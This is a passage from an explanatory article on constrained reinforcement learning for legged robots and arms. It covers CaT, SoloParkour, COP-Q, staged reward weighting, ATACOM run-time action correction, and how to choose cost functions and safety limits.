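*CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), by Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), replaces the multiplier with a termination rule. Each violation carries a probability $\delta$ that the robot loses all future reward. The algorithm applies this rule by multiplying the future reward it uses for learning by $1-\delta$, without restarting the simulation.

Suppose a robot receives the same reward $r$ at every step and violates a constraint at every step. Its value $V$ is the current reward plus the discounted future value it expects to keep:

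$$V = r+\gamma(1-\delta)V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effect of violating depends on the sign of the reward:

| Reward per step | Value without violations | Value with $\delta = 0.1$ at every step |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | about 9.2 |
| −1 | −100 | about −9.2 |

When the reward is positive, constant violations reduce the robot's value by more than 90 per cent. When the reward is negative, the robot gains by violating the constraint, as the robot in the pillar example did by crashing early. CaT's published algorithm also multiplies the current reward by $1-\delta$, which lowers the 9.2 to about 8.3 but does not fix the problem with negative rewards.

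A survival bonus fixes this, as it does for early crashes. Adding 2 to every reward changes −1 to +1, so violations reduce the agent's return. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for non-negative rewards. A constant added to the reward gives the agent an incentive to survive, and the size of the constant acts as a Lagrange multiplier. They also show that this kind of method can't replace a limit on total cost, because in some problems the expected cost grows without bound while the probability of survival stays the same.

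In CaT, the probability depends on how badly the robot breaks each limit:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the worst recent violations, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability the constraint can produce. If a motor exceeds its torque limit by 0.5 newton-metres, the worst recent excess is 2 and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.2, then $\delta$ is 0.05. Because $\delta$ is larger for worse violations, the robot can learn to recover from them.

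Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive foot forces, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for all other constraints. When they set it to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some constraint and so never receives useful feedback.

On flat ground in simulation, a four-legged Solo-12 robot trained with CaT earned more reward than one trained with another constrained method and exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the other method. The physical robot attempted stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79.4 per cent of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. Motion-capture cameras tracked its position so it could use a prepared map of the terrain.

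The researchers also tried making the task a constraint on how closely the robot follows its commanded velocity. Success rose to 90.6 per cent, mainly because the robot would now climb stairs sideways, but torque violations rose to 1.7 per cent. When both the task and the safety limits were constraints, the robot seems to have broken the safety limits more often in order to meet the task constraint.

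The follow-up, *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to setting safety as a constraint and letting the rest emerge. The main reward is speed in the commanded direction, up to the commanded speed. The researchers add 0.5 per step and raise any negative total to zero. Using a depth camera, the Solo-12 learned to climb a 40 cm step, one and a half times its height, leap a 35 cm gap and crawl under obstacles 20 cm off the ground. It succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts on average. No reward term measures climbing, leaping or crawling, though the designers built a type of training terrain for each skill and used constraints to encourage a particular walking style.

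When the researchers removed the constraints from the second stage of training, in which the robot learns to use its camera, the robot got further along the simulated courses but broke the limits much more often. They judged those policies unsuitable for the physical robot.

### Safety first or the task first

A robot can also break a limit because it misjudges how risky its actions are. Many algorithms train several neural networks to predict future reward and future safety, and use the disagreement between them to make cautious estimates. In *COP-Q*, Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual ways of doing this are flawed. If the algorithm lowers each estimate separately, it can underestimate the reward so much that the robot learns slowly. If it combines reward and safety into one score first, a cautious total can still contain an overconfident estimate of safety.

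COP-Q makes the safety estimate first, using only the disagreement about safety. It then adjusts the reward estimate according to how the two are correlated. For a task in which both count equally, the formulas work out as

$$Q'_c=\mu_c-\frac{\beta\sigma_c}{\sqrt2}, \qquad Q'_r=\mu_r-\frac{\beta\sigma_r}{\sqrt2}\left(\rho+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right)$$

where $c$ stands for safety and $r$ for reward. $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the spread between the networks, $\beta$ sets the level of caution and $\rho$ is the correlation. With no correlation, the bracket equals 1. With a correlation of −0.41, the average reported for a simulated humanoid, it is about 0.5, so the algorithm lowers the reward estimate by only half as much. The safety estimate stays equally cautious in both cases.

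Li and colleagues counted falls in 1,000 test episodes for four simulated bodies:

| Method | One-legged hopper | Two-legged walker | Four-legged ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each estimate lowered, shared networks | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Each estimate lowered, separate networks | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Combined score | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

The striking humanoid result may reflect faster learning more than cautious behaviour, because humanoids trained with the other three methods fell in more than 90 per cent of episodes and had hardly learned to stay upright. The ant, which is naturally stable, showed no improvement.

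The "safety" signal in this test also includes forward speed. The researchers included speed partly because the networks' estimates differ too little when the signal records only whether the robot is upright. With that simpler signal, COP-Q lost its advantage and training became unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. This is a serious limitation for collision avoidance, where the obvious signal is also binary and records a rare event.

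In a separate set of simulated navigation tasks, Li and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 10 per 400-step episode. COP-Q's average cost settled below or close to the limit. Two methods that were more cautious than COP-Q had almost no cost but reached far fewer goals. They were safer than the designer had required, but the constrained formulation doesn't reward reducing cost further below the limit.

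Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, put the task first instead. Their method uses weights, not constraints, because they argue that goals such as saving energy and moving smoothly have no natural limit. Less is always better, so any threshold would be arbitrary. The reward is

$$r_w=(1-w)\,r_{\text{task}}+w\,r_{\text{behaviour}}$$

Training starts with $w = 0$. When the task reward stops improving, the algorithm raises $w$ to its target over 200,000 steps. It stores the two rewards separately, so it can recalculate the total for old experience and keep learning from it.

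Introducing the full reward only in a second stage of training, instead of from the start, raised the success rate of simulated robot arms from 62.1 to 97.6 per cent at a target weight of 0.25. For a simulated mobile robot, success rose from 52.4 to 65.8 per cent, averaged over three target weights. The timing of the switch made little difference as long as the first stage was long enough. But the order of training can't make up for a badly chosen weight. At a target of 0.75, the arms almost never succeeded with either method.

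The mobile robot had to avoid walls and moving obstacles, but its reward had no collision penalty. Freitag and colleagues found that a penalty mainly hindered exploration and did not produce better final policies. A collision still ended the episode, so the robot did not receive the reward of 10 for reaching the goal. The researchers also scaled most of the other terms to between −1 and 1, rather than between −1 and 0, so that the robot would not learn to crash immediately.

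### Correcting actions at run time

None of these training methods stops a finished policy from choosing a dangerous action. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding protection at run time. Pham and colleagues, for example, had their robot arm replace each unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

ATACOM goes further by giving the policy only safe actions to choose from. Its developers explain the idea in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) with a point moving on a sphere. The point stays on the sphere if its velocity is always tangent to the surface. ATACOM treats the set of states that satisfy the constraints as such a surface and translates each of the policy's actions into motion along it.

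Staying clear of a wall is an inequality, which doesn't define a surface, so ATACOM adds an extra variable to turn it into an equation. For example, a designer could write the distance to the wall as $x = \mu^2$, which can never be negative. Differentiating gives

$$\dot x = 2\mu\dot\mu$$

The policy can choose any value for $\dot\mu$. If it chooses −1, the robot approaches the wall at 2 m/s when it is 1 metre away, where $\mu$ is 1, and at 0.2 m/s when it is 1 cm away, where $\mu$ is 0.1. Its speed is zero at the wall. The robot slows down however badly the policy has been trained, so it can explore from the start of training without hitting the wall.

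That protection requires a lot of prior knowledge:

- The designer must know how the robot's joints move its body.
- Each constraint must be a differentiable formula of quantities the robot controls, such as joint positions and speeds.
- If the robot doesn't accept velocity or acceleration commands directly, it needs a model or controller that converts them into motor commands.

A digital controller acts in steps, and a straight step along a tangent to the constraint surface ends slightly off it. On a sphere of radius 1, a step of 0.1 ends about 0.005 outside the surface. ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the robot back. A faster controller makes the error smaller but never zero. In simulated air hockey, a planar robot and a Kuka arm using ATACOM learned to play with few constraint violations.

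Other moving agents are harder to handle because the robot doesn't control them. Robohub gives the example of prey that avoids every predator at each step but still ends up trapped by the group. A robot among people or cars could likewise be left with no safe action.

Run-time protection can also enforce a budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining budget into a limit on the cost of the next action. If a robot has used 9 of its 10 units of cost with 100 steps left, an even split would allow 0.01 per step. Enforcing the limit requires a reliable estimate of each action's cost before the robot takes it.

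Any such check depends on the robot's sensors. *Physical AI* warns that an outdated estimate of the robot's state can mislead both the planner and the safety check. If the robot is moving at 1 m/s, an estimate that is 0.2 seconds old is off by 20 cm, and a safety check that uses it has the same error as the planner.

### Choosing the costs and the limits

A constraint protects a robot only from what its cost function measures. The *SoloParkour* robot had limits on torque, joint speed, foot force and much else, but its designers had not thought of the current drawn from its batteries. The policy probably drew more current than the batteries could supply, and Chane-Sane and colleagues believe this damaged the batteries during the experiments. They suggest adding a constraint on current, just as a designer adds a reward term after finding that one is missing.

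The definition of the cost matters too. Kim and colleagues' body-contact cost is 1 whether the contact is a light brush or a heavy blow. Like the contact penalties for Hao's arm, a limit on contact creates no safety margin, so a designer who wants one needs a separate cost for being too close.

A robot's specifications list some limits, such as the torque its motors can take, and Kim and colleagues' software read those torque limits automatically. But the acceptable number of collisions per episode is a judgement about harm that no specification provides. People can at least discuss "one contact in 1,000 runs" more easily than a penalty weight of 0.5.

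A limit that is sensible on one terrain can be wrong on another. CaT normally applies its style constraints, such as keeping the body level, only on flat ground. Enforcing them everywhere cut success on the physical obstacle course from 79.4 to 34.4 per cent, because a robot can't climb a platform without tilting its body.

The designer also has to be able to check that the robot stays within the limit. If the limit is one collision in 10,000 episodes, confirming this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 episodes without a collision. That is feasible in a simulator, but the result then depends on the simulator's contact physics.
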